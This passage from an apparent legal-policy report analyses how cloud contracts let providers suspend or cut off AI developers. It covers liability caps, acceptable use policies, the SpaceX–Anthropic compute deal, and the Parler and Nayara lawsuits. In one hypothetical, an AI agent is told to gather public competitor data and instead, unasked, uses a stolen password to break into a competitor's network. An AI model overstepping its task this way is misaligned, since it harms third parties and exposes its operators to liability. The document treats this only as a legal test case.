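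The exclusions matter more than the size of the cap. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits, revenue or customers, for the value of the customer's content, or for the unavailability of its services. These are the main losses a suspension causes. If the delay cost Halden $10 million in sales, the exclusions would bar that claim however high the cap was. They would probably also bar a claim for the value of the weights if AWS had deleted them. Providers normally compensate customers for outages with service credits, which are discounts on later bills, but AWS gives none for suspensions.

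The cap can also be very low, because it depends on past payments, not on the size of the loss. A law firm that pays $500 a month for a hosted model could recover at most $6,000, even if it lost a major client when the model stopped working. AWS usually bills monthly, so a customer suspended in its first weeks may have paid nothing, and its cap could be zero.

Google's terms are slightly better for customers. They exclude indirect losses and lost revenue, profits, savings and goodwill, but do not separately exclude unavailability or the value of data, so Halden could argue that the cost of repeating lost training was a direct loss. Google also bases its liability cap on fees for the whole cloud platform, whereas AWS counts only payments for the services that gave rise to the liability. If AWS wrongly blocked a cheap login service and Halden's whole product stopped working, AWS could argue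 that only the fees for the login service counted.

Both contracts apply the cap to the customer as well as the provider, with an exception that mostly benefits the provider. Customers must cover certain losses, without any cap, when outsiders bring claims against the provider over the customer's conduct. If Halden's model helped someone attack a hospital and the hospital sued AWS, Halden might have to pay AWS's entire loss. The providers also promise to cover customers' losses without a cap, but only for claims that the providers' services infringe someone's intellectual property.

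Neither contract limits liability where the law forbids it. For customers in the European Union who contract with AWS's European company, the cap and exclusions also do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

### Do the policies cover dangerous AI?

Google's acceptable use policy for its cloud services mostly prohibits familiar kinds of abuse. Customers may not use the services, or let their users use them, to break the law, violate other people's rights, commit fraud, spread viruses, send spam or break into Google's own services. Google has added a statement that the policy applies to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision.

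Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is a separate policy for people who use generative AI in Google's products. It bans dangerous activities and any violation of applicable law. It would apply to a law firm calling Google's Gemini model, but probably not to Halden when it trains its own model on rented machines. The AWS agreement requires customers to follow AWS's policies and all laws that apply to their use of its services.

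How well these rules deal with AI depends on what has gone wrong.

#### A model that helps with cyberattacks

Criminals who use Halden's model on Google's machines to write and spread malware break Google's policy, and so does Halden if it allows them to continue. A model that is merely capable of such work less clearly breaks the policy, since security researchers need similar abilities to find and fix weaknesses. Google's documentation lists a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini, so Google could hardly treat the ability alone as a breach.

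AWS could suspend Halden without identifying a crime or a breach if it reasonably determined that Halden's use of its services posed a security risk to anyone. Google's comparable power covers threats to its own services, infrastructure and customers, and those customers' users. If the likely victim were a hospital with no link to Google, Google would have to rely on its acceptable use policy or another ground.

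#### An unreported training run

Neither the AWS agreement nor Google's acceptable use policy mentions the size of a training run. If no law required Halden to report the run, failing to report it would not violate either document. If a law did require a report, AWS could point to Halden's promise to obey the law, and Google could point to its ban on using the services for an "unlawful" purpose. Halden might reply that the training itself was legal and that it broke the law only by not filing the report.

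The liability ground may not solve this problem for AWS. Halden's own fine would not count, because the ground concerns liability that falls on AWS, its affiliates or a third party. The ground would apply if the law also made cloud providers responsible for unreported runs. Otherwise AWS might have to rely on its right to terminate with 30 days' notice, and a 30-day training run would be finished by then.

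#### An agent that breaks into other systems

Suppose Halden tells an agent to collect public information about competitors, and the agent, without being asked to, uses a stolen password to enter one competitor's network. Google forbids customers to use its services "to violate" the rights of others, and Halden could argue that this wording covers only violations it intended. The argument is not very strong, because Google says the policy covers agents, but it might lead to a dispute about who was at fault.

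AWS can avoid that dispute by suspending first and leaving the question of intention for later. Halden is responsible for activity under its account, whether or not Halden authorised it, and the agent plainly poses a security risk to a third party. The liability ground would also apply, because the competitor might sue. Google could act just as quickly if the agent had attacked another Google customer. If the competitor used a different cloud, Google might have to give Halden 24 hours before suspending it, and a fast agent could do much more damage in that time.

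#### A breach of AI law with no victim yet

If a law required developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and Halden skipped the tests, Google's ban on unlawful purposes might cover the violation even if nobody had been harmed. Google's separate power to suspend immediately for legal reasons would not automatically apply, because Google must reasonably believe that the law requires the suspension itself.

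AWS would have to show that the law applied to Halden's use of its services and that the breach was material, or find another ground. The liability ground could help, because it requires only that liability is possible. If the same law penalised businesses that used untested models, the law firm, which is a "third party", could be liable. If the law penalised only Halden, AWS could not rely on this ground. It might then argue that an untested model was a security risk, but it would need some reason to think that the model was actually dangerous.

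### Model makers' rules and the closures in greater China

A customer can lose access for breaking the model maker's own usage rules, called pass-through terms, even when the cloud provider has no complaint. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells access to them through several clouds. According to Google's documentation, Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude on Google Cloud unless the customer has another agreement with Anthropic. Those terms require customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy, its policy on supported countries and regions, and its extra terms for particular services. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also requires customers to follow the cloud provider's policies, so the law firm has to satisfy both companies.

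Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* adds conditions to the customer's cloud contract for the most powerful models. Someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept it once for each project. Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, although some customers can obtain an exemption. Google and the model maker use automated tools to look for abuse. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, customers must also share the logged prompts and answers with Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore check suspected abuse more easily on Google's cloud than on AWS, which does not share such data with model makers.

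Google may respond to severe or repeated abuse by suspending access to its AI platform or to "Google Cloud services". Under these terms, a law firm could lose access to its stored files and website, as well as to Claude, because one employee misused the model. A customer who ignores Google's questions about suspicious prompts risks the same suspension.

Customers who use Grok models through Microsoft's Foundry service must follow the acceptable use policy of xAI, which makes Grok. Microsoft's terms name xAI as an "intended third-party beneficiary", which lets xAI enforce the policy against customers even though it did not sign the contract. The general terms of AWS and Google largely rule out such rights for outsiders, so a model maker on those clouds would normally need its own agreement with the customer, or the provider's help, to enforce its rules.

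In mid-September 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began a new compliance sweep that led to the closure of Claude accounts belonging to many AWS and Microsoft customers in greater China, according to unnamed sources cited in *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. The sources said the two companies' sales staff in China had previously asked people in Africa and the Americas to help open accounts abroad to get around regional limits. According to the report, Anthropic looked harder for the actual user this time, so registering an account elsewhere no longer gave much protection.

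Leiphone also reported that a Singapore account had been caught because of the Mid-Autumn Festival. China had made the preceding Sunday a working day to make up for the holiday. The account was presumably busy that Sunday, when most offices in Singapore would have been closed. If so, Anthropic could have inferred that its users were in China from the timing of their requests, without reading any of them. The same method could wrongly flag a Singapore company whose staff worked that weekend.

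Anthropic's policy on supported regions would explain the closures even if the customers broke none of AWS's or Microsoft's own rules. But if AWS's standard agreement governed some of the accounts, those customers may have broken it too, because it forbids transferring login details to anyone else.

Some customers reportedly planned not to pay their bills because they could no longer use the accounts. Leiphone estimated that the two cloud companies could lose several hundred million dollars. Under AWS's standard terms, those customers would still owe for what they had already used and could not deduct their own losses. The terms also allow suspension for non-payment, so a customer who had lost only Claude could lose its machines and stored data by refusing to pay.

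## Contracts negotiated with large AI developers

Halden's 10,000 chips cost it $21.6 million a month. Under agreements signed in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, about 58 times as much, for roughly 325,000 chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has owned data centres since it took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026.

A customer of that size cannot easily accept standard terms, which let the provider end the contract on 30 days' notice and change much of it by posting a new version online. If the provider left, few other companies would have enough spare chips to replace it. The provider also wants different terms, because it may have to build a data centre and borrow heavily before the customer pays anything. The two sides therefore negotiate their own contract and usually keep it confidential. Outsiders learn about it mainly when either company sells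 shares to the public and has to describe its important business relationships to investors.

### Four terms that change a provider's power

**Reserved capacity** is a set of machines that the provider holds for one customer for an agreed period. Withholding them is a breach of contract unless another clause allows it. Reservation also makes it easier to cut off that customer without affecting others, since no one else is using the machines.

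A **minimum payment commitment** obliges the customer to pay an agreed amount whether or not it uses the service. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus attributed 96% of its revenue for the previous year to such contracts. A customer that leaves after a warning still owes the money, so the provider can be fairly strict. But a provider that wrongly cuts off a customer's access may lose its claim to the payments, which it may have borrowed against.

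The customer's commitment also depends on the provider delivering. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, explained that if SpaceX missed its 30 September deadline for supplying the chips, Google could leave after a one-month grace period or take fewer chips for a lower fee.

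**Termination for cause** ends a contract because the other party has broken it, usually after notice and a set time to fix the breach (a cure period). A provider that relies on it must be ready to prove the breach, and if it is wrong, it could lose the rest of a multi-billion-dollar contract.

**Termination for convenience** requires no breach or explanation. The 30-day right in AWS's and Google's standard terms is an example. However, a provider that objects to what a customer's model does has to wait out the notice period. With 90 days' notice, a 60-day training run like Halden's could start the day the notice arrived and finish 30 days before the contract ended. To stop the run sooner, the provider would need a separate right to suspend.

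Either kind of termination can trigger a fee. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply computing power to Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and obtained an option to buy the company. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its share prospectus, SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees if it ended the option agreement, or if Cursor ended it over a material breach that SpaceX had failed to cure. These fees protected Cursor against a failed takeover, and they do not show what SpaceX could do if Cursor misused its chips. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a similar fee to deter a cut-off.

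### How the SpaceX–Anthropic terms changed

Anthropic was short of chips when it made the deal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Three filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) show how the terms developed. SpaceX filed its first prospectus on 20 May and amended it on 3 June, and Anthropic filed its own on 26 October. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the relevant passage of SpaceX's first prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the terms in Anthropic's prospectus with SpaceX's.

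| | SpaceX, 20 May | SpaceX, 3 June | Anthropic, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion, less in May and June | $1.25 billion, less in May and June | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December |
| Total if the deal runs its full term | Nearly $45 billion | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | May 2029 | During 2029 |
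| When either side may first give notice | No waiting period mentioned | After three months | After January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

SpaceX proposed the right to leave. Musk wrote on X that the company had asked for a short deal because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. In the June prospectus, SpaceX likewise told investors that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects. SpaceX trains the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. Its stated reason for wanting an exit was commercial, but because it can leave without giving a reason, it could also leave over safety.

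By October SpaceX had given up some of its freedom to terminate in exchange for a much larger contract. Under the June terms it could have given notice from about August, but under the new terms neither company can do so until the initial periods end. The filing gives only the months in which those periods end, so if SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, one agreement would end in April or at the start of May 2027, and the other between the end of May and the end of June.

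The $120.5 billion is therefore much less firm than it looks. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) describes it as a ceiling. If both agreements ended on 31 May 2027, Anthropic would have paid at most $18.6 billion for the six months from December, plus whatever it paid while SpaceX was still delivering the chips.

The new dates became public because Anthropic also decided to sell shares. In its August report to investors, SpaceX mentioned only an initial period of "a number of months" and did not name Anthropic.

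Two other SpaceX contracts have similar termination terms. Either side can end the Google contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. SpaceX's deal with Reflection AI, a developer of open-source models, allows termination on the same notice after three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

### Could SpaceX reclaim the chips if Claude did harm?

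Shortly after Anthropic announced the deal, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduced both posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

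Neither company has disclosed a term that gives SpaceX this right. The June prospectus covers the chips, the payments, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, but does not mention harm. Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) noted that the condition was also missing from the press release, and neither could establish whether it was in the contract.

The full agreements may still contain an acceptable use policy, a right to suspend or a clause close to Musk's words. SpaceX did not file them, and when SEC staff asked why, its lawyers replied that they were ordinary business contracts on which the company did not substantially depend. If the agreements do use Musk's words, the companies could easily disagree about what those words cover. For example, they might dispute whether the harm done by a model that helped a criminal break into a hospital's network counts as harm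 to "humanity".

Without such a clause, SpaceX would have to rely on notice. It could give notice over any harm, real or imagined, but not before the new year, and Anthropic could keep using the chips for 90 days after the notice. That would be far too slow in an emergency. To take the chips back at once, SpaceX would need an express right to suspend, a breach serious enough to justify immediate termination, or a government order. If it switched the chips off without any of these, it would risk a very large claim from Anthropic.

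### Project Nimbus

A powerful customer can also negotiate a contract that removes the provider's right to suspend service. Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. In October 2025 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, that the companies may not suspend or withdraw Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would reportedly face financial penalties and legal action for breach of contract. Israeli officials had reportedly wanted this protection in case employees, shareholders or campaigners put pressure on the companies.

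Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations, and has maintained that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. Amazon denied having any process for getting around binding legal orders. Both companies were responding mostly to another claim in the story, that a secret signal would tell Israel when a foreign authority had obtained its data.

Google's position and The Guardian's account may both be accurate. A contract can require the customer to follow a policy but bar the provider from suspending or cutting off service, the usual remedy for a breach. Under such a contract, Google could still complain, negotiate or perhaps sue.

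The Guardian's sources also said that Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and hurt its chances by refusing some of Israel's demands. Microsoft was later able to disable services for an Israeli military unit, as described above. That unit may have moved its recordings to AWS under Nimbus. If it did, Amazon might have no contractual right to disable the unit's services.

### Would a provider cut off its largest customer?

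Once SpaceX has delivered all the chips, three months without Anthropic's payments would cost it $9.3 billion in revenue.

That would be a very large loss of revenue for SpaceX. The company had revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a single unnamed customer provided 34.5% of it, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic's payments rose to $9.3 billion a quarter and SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, Anthropic would provide about half of the total. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that SpaceX already made more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.

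Other specialist providers have depended even more on one customer. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. A provider that dependent has strong reasons not to look too hard for breaches, because enforcing a safety rule mostly benefits the public while its shareholders and lenders bear the cost. It would probably prefer a private warning to a suspension, and would want much better evidence before acting against its largest customer than against a company like Halden.

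The $9.3 billion is a worst case because it assumes that the chips stand idle. Anthropic would keep paying during the 90-day notice period, which would give SpaceX time to find another customer. If SpaceX then rented out all the chips at a 10% discount, it would lose $930 million a quarter. In the June letter to the SEC, its lawyers wrote that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, and that SpaceX could otherwise use it for its own models.

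The lawyers had a reason to be optimistic, because the less SpaceX depended on Anthropic, the weaker the case for making it file the agreements. They were also writing about a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, and finding tenants for $3.1 billion a month is harder. Only a few companies could rent a large share of that capacity, and some of them are building their own data centres. Using the chips for Grok would avoid the need for tenants but bring in no rent.

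In November the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could profit from giving notice. If computing power became scarcer, he said, SpaceX could end the agreements and offer Anthropic new ones at two or three times the price. At double the price, SpaceX could leave the chips idle for three months and make up the loss in the next three. Palihapitiya assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow the building of data centres. Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX's income would fall if computing power became cheap and plentiful. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the exchange.

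#### Notice as a threat

SpaceX might be able to influence Anthropic without cutting it off. Ninety days is long enough to copy a model's weights but not to build a data centre. Musk has said that SpaceX needs eight or nine months to bring one into operation and that its competitors typically need two and a half years. Even if he overstates SpaceX's advantage, Anthropic would have to replace the chips with capacity that already existed or was nearly ready.

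Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, shows how hard that might be. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic received $5 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic does not name the supplier. It plans to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity, but $213.8 billion of its future commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or premises, or can still be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that sum by the end of September 2027, so most of this capacity will probably arrive well after SpaceX is free to give notice.

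Anthropic would keep operating if SpaceX stopped supplying it, because it has other suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But it would probably have to limit usage or delay training, as it did in early 2026, when usage limits frustrated customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that those customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic remains bound by billions of dollars in computing commitments. Even a few months of shortage could therefore be expensive.

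If SpaceX asked for an extra safety test in early 2027 and hinted that it might otherwise give notice, Anthropic would have good reason to agree, even if its contract didn't require the test. SpaceX could also use such a hint to get a higher price or hold back a competitor, and Anthropic would have trouble telling what SpaceX's motive was.

The threat will weaken as Anthropic gains other capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also intends to set up its own data centres. If chips become plentiful, Anthropic could switch providers more easily, and SpaceX would struggle to find another customer as large. A provider's willingness to enforce its rules against such a customer may then depend more on the price of computing power than on how serious the breach is.

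## Court challenges by a customer who has been cut off

After a cut-off, a customer can ask a court for money or for an injunction ordering the provider to restore service. Halden would usually need the injunction more, because money would come long after its users had left, and the standard contracts limit how much it could recover.

The best-known US case, *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*, involved a social network rather than an AI company, but the contract was AWS's standard agreement. Halden would probably bring much the same claims.

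### Four claims and the usual answers

The table lists what a customer must prove for each claim. It draws on two documents from the Parler dispute: the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, and Parler's *Complaint* (2021) in a later state case. The first three claims fall under the law of Washington state, where AWS has its headquarters, and the fourth falls under federal law.

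| Claim | What the customer must prove | The provider's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The contract imposed a duty, the provider broke it, and the customer lost money as a result | The contract allowed the cut-off, often because the customer broke it first |
| Breach of the duty of good faith | The contract left a decision to the provider, which made it in bad faith | It had an honest reason, and the contract gave it the choice |
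| Interference with business relations | The customer had a contract or business prospect; the provider knew of it, deliberately caused it to fail, and had an improper purpose or used improper means; the customer suffered a loss | It was only using its own contractual rights |
| Antitrust, under section 1 of the Sherman Act | The provider made an agreement with someone else that unreasonably restrained trade | It acted alone |

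The good-faith claim matters most where a contract is vague or one-sided. Washington law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, and the duty applies when one party has discretion over a term. According to the authorities Parler cited, a court can consider the customer's reasonable expectations, industry custom and the provider's motive. Halden might therefore lose the argument over the wording of a suspension clause and still win by proving that the provider used the clause as a pretext.

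Providers reply that their contracts leave the decision to them. Lamm (2023), in *Amazon Can Ban Offensive Reviewers, Judge Rules*, reported that a Washington federal judge dismissed a suit by a shopper who lost the right to post reviews on Amazon's store, ruling that Amazon had "sole discretion" to deny access. That ruling would help AWS less against Halden, because the current cloud agreement requires AWS to "reasonably determine" that a ground for suspension exists.

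Interference is harder to prove. A provider knows that Halden has customers such as the law firm, but using a contractual right in good faith is not improper under Washington law. So if the contract claim fails, the interference claim tends to fail too, unless Halden can show something more, such as a plan by the provider to cut it off and then sell the law firm a rival model.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

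Parler described itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter. It signed up with AWS in June 2018 and, by its own count, had 15 million accounts by January 2021. It did not screen posts in advance, and mostly removed them after someone complained. Its agreement with AWS required it to "ensure" that its users' posts followed AWS's acceptable use policy, which prohibited abusive and "otherwise objectionable" content.

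The two companies gave different accounts of the warnings. AWS told the court that it had repeatedly raised its concerns over several weeks and that Parler had not dealt with them properly. Parler replied that it had always quickly removed the problem posts AWS had forwarded from time to time since 17 November 2020, and that AWS had called the latest complaint "resolved" on 7 January 2021.

Supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. AWS sent Parler 75 more posts on 8 January and another 33 on 9 January. Parler says it deleted them all, but it admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

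On the evening of 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, about 31 hours later. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective process for following AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". It promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere. Parler went offline overnight on 10–11 January and sued in the morning.

#### The 30-day cure period

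Parler argued that AWS had broken the contract by not giving it 30 days to fix the problem. One clause did let either party terminate over a material breach that was still unfixed 30 days after notice.

Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend a customer for any breach, and Parler did not deny that some posts had violated the policy. AWS said it had only suspended the account, while Parler called it a termination, but Rothstein found that this made no difference because the agreement allowed either step in the same circumstances. She concluded that Parler was unlikely to win.

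In its later complaint, Parler disputed this reading, arguing that if AWS could terminate immediately for any breach, it would never have to wait 30 days and the cure period would protect nobody. Parler also argued that no social network can stop every bad post before it appears, so a strict duty to "ensure" compliance would put all of them in breach. It added that AWS had known how Parler handled posts for more than two years and had never called its method a breach.

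These are reasonable arguments, and courts also tend to read unclear terms against the company that wrote them. But AWS could answer that the cure period still had a purpose. It applied when a customer wanted to terminate over AWS's breach, and AWS could choose to use it when a customer's breach was not urgent.

Lawyers who commented on the ruling gave Parler little chance. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, one of the two contributors said the result on the cure period felt unfair, but still called a contract claim against a hosting company "a hail mary case at best", since every such company reserves the right to suspend customers who break its policy.

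Parler might do better under AWS's current terms, which normally require AWS to wait 30 days after suspending a customer before terminating the contract. Parler alleged that AWS had said by phone that the suspension was effectively a termination, and that AWS had refused Parler's offer to adopt Amazon's own AI moderation system. If Parler could prove this, it could argue that AWS had terminated too early. But AWS would still have been entitled to suspend the account that weekend, so Parler would have gone offline anyway.

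#### The evidence of collusion

Parler also claimed that AWS had shut it down to help Twitter, which had recently signed a large contract with AWS. Rothstein called the evidence "dwindlingly slight". Parler had nothing to show that AWS and Twitter had acted together, and an AWS executive swore that, to the executive's knowledge, the companies had never discussed Parler.

Parler mainly argued that AWS had punished it for the kind of posts that AWS tolerated on Twitter. But Twitter's main feed did not yet run on AWS's machines, so AWS could not have suspended that feed. The interference claim also failed, because Parler had offered only speculation about an improper purpose, and the evidence so far suggested that AWS was reacting to Parler's own breach.

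Parler later added that an AWS representative had asked on 7 and 8 January whether Trump was joining the network. The timing does not prove an agreement with Twitter, though it may look suspicious. A customer would normally need internal emails to prove one, and it usually gets those through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over evidence. Parler requested an injunction before discovery had begun.

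#### The test for an injunction

Parler wanted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept it online until the court had decided the case. To get one, a customer must show four things:

- it will probably win the case;
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of fairness between the two sides favours it;
- the order would serve the public interest.

Federal courts in the western states also accept a weaker case that raises "serious questions" if the customer would suffer much more than the provider. The customer must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

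Rothstein wrote that Parler's chance of winning was "not a close call". That was enough to defeat the request, but she also considered the other points, including irreparable harm, which is harm that money cannot put right. Being driven out of business can qualify, and Parler said it faced "extinction". But it had also conceded that damages could compensate for much of the harm. Rothstein made no finding on whether the company was likely to collapse.

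The judge accepted that Parler might lose more money than AWS. But an injunction would have forced AWS to host violent posts before Parler had a better system for removing them. Ruling two weeks after the Capitol riot, she rejected any suggestion that this would serve the public.

This part of the ruling would help a provider that had cut off an AI customer over safety. If the provider could persuade the judge that restoring service would be dangerous, it might not need to prove that the customer's model had hurt anyone.

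#### What the ruling left open

Ten days after Parler sued, Rothstein ruled only on whether Parler's claims were likely to succeed, and she did not dismiss any of them. Parler had not yet brought its good-faith claim. Rothstein also had no constitutional question to decide, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts governments, not private companies like AWS.

Parler found another host and returned on 15 February. Government Technology's *Conservative Social Media Platform Moves to Sue Amazon* noted that the relaunch had made moot Parler's original accusation that Amazon had effectively killed its business. Parler dropped the federal case on 2 March and filed a new one in state court the same day, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. The new suit added claims of bad faith, defamation and unfair business practices.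 Parler said it had lost tens of millions of current and future users and hundreds of millions of dollars in annual advertising revenue.

Amazon moved the new case to federal court. In September 2021 Rothstein sent it back to the state court in King County, as The Chronicle's *Parler's dispute with Amazon headed back to King County Superior Court* reported. The federal court therefore never made a final ruling on whether AWS had broken the contract.

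### Nayara Energy v. Microsoft

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, got its service back much faster than Parler, although no court ordered Microsoft to restore it. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company on 18 July 2025. Employees lost access to their official email and the company data they needed for daily work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for email.

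Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), it complained that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to products for which it had "fully paid-up licences". Nayara argued that the suspension broke its services agreement, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. It asked for temporary relief under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court protect a party while the dispute goes to private arbitration.

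In *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), the Delhi High Court issued three short orders and decided little. On 28 July, Nayara's lawyers asked the judge to make Microsoft continue the services for the time being. Nobody appeared for Microsoft, and the judge only told Nayara to notify the company and set a hearing for two days later.

Microsoft had restored the services by that hearing. Nayara wanted the main case to continue, but the Delhi High Court closed it, allowed Nayara to file again if necessary and left all the parties' arguments open. On 6 August the court added that Nayara could send Microsoft a list of grievances, which Microsoft would then have to address.

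The judge never ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the contract or whether EU sanctions could excuse a breach. The orders therefore do not support Nayara's claim that the court had decided the petition in its favour, which WorldECR reported in *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025).

The lawsuit may still have helped, since Microsoft restored service within days of the filing. But Microsoft also said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU, and it had other reasons to settle the matter, including bad publicity in a large market. For a customer in Nayara's position, a lawsuit is a reasonable way to get a provider's attention, even if it is unlikely to bring a quick ruling.

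#### The later order against SAP

Nayara did win an order against another supplier. The Indian arm of SAP, a German maker of business software, had blocked Nayara's access to technical support in July 2025. In September 2026 the Delhi High Court told SAP India to restore its services immediately, according to Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*. The court found that the suspension was "prima facie" (on a first look at the evidence) a breach of contract (Business Standard, *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services*, 2026). The order is temporary, according to Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026).

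SAP India argued that it could not provide the service without its German parent. According to Bar and Bench, its lawyer said that SAP's officials would be jailed in Germany if they restored it. The court ordered restoration anyway. Being able to sue an Indian subsidiary in an Indian court probably helped Nayara. But the order came about 14 months after SAP had blocked Nayara's access, and few AI companies could wait that long for their computing power.

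### How much money a customer could recover

Suppose a customer pays its provider $2 million a year and loses $20 million because of a wrongful suspension. The contract excludes lost profits and caps the provider's liability at twelve months' fees. A court would first subtract any lost profits from the $20 million and then apply the cap to the rest. The customer would recover nothing if the entire loss was lost profits, and at most $2 million otherwise.

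| Lost profits | Other losses, such as repeating training or renting replacement chips | Left after the exclusion | Recovered after the $2 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| $19.2 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| $16 million | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |

Even in the best of these cases, the customer recovers a tenth of its loss. Each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so if the case cost the customer $1.5 million, it would keep $500,000 of the $2 million it recovered. It might get even less under AWS's terms, which have wider exclusions.

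Courts in many US states will not enforce these limits if the provider deliberately did wrong, although the rules vary and an honest mistake would not count. A customer can also try to avoid the limits by bringing claims that do not depend on the contract. Parler stressed in its complaint that the alleged defamation had nothing to do with its AWS agreement, presumably to keep the agreement's limits from applying. Federal law triples the damages for a successful antitrust claim, so the $20 million loss would bring $60 million, but the customer would need much better evidence than Parler had.

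The contract's limits on damages may also strengthen a customer's request for an injunction. If the contract rules out nearly all compensation, the customer can argue that money is not an adequate remedy and that only an order restoring service will help. The English Court of Appeal accepted this kind of argument in *AB v CD* (2014), a dispute over the termination of a licence for an online marketplace. It reasoned that a company which agrees to limited damages has not agreed to let the other side break the contract. A US provider would answer that signing a contract that limits damages should not let a customer turn ordinary financial harm into irreparable harm.

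### Section 230(c)(2) and the removal of objectionable material

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. The main provision of subsection (c)(2) also protects a provider of an "interactive computer service" from liability for voluntary, good-faith decisions to restrict access to material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the material is legal.

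A cloud provider that removes a customer's violent posts has a fairly natural argument for protection under section 230. Amazon raised this defense against Parler, but Judge Rothstein did not mention it in her ruling, as Eric Goldman's blog pointed out. She did not need to address it because she had already found that Parler's claims were likely to fail.

Stopping a training run is a poor fit because the provider is halting a computation, and usually nobody outside the company can see the material involved. The provider may also have no objection to the material. If it stops Halden for training a very large model without reporting it, it is objecting to the unreported training rather than to anything offensive in Halden's files.

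The provider could argue that the model's weights are "material" and that a dangerous model is "otherwise objectionable". The wording allows this reading, but courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Weights that might help someone attack a power grid have little in common with obscene or harassing content. The argument would be stronger if Halden's training data contained sexual images of real people, or if the provider had blocked a finished model that was producing such images for the public.

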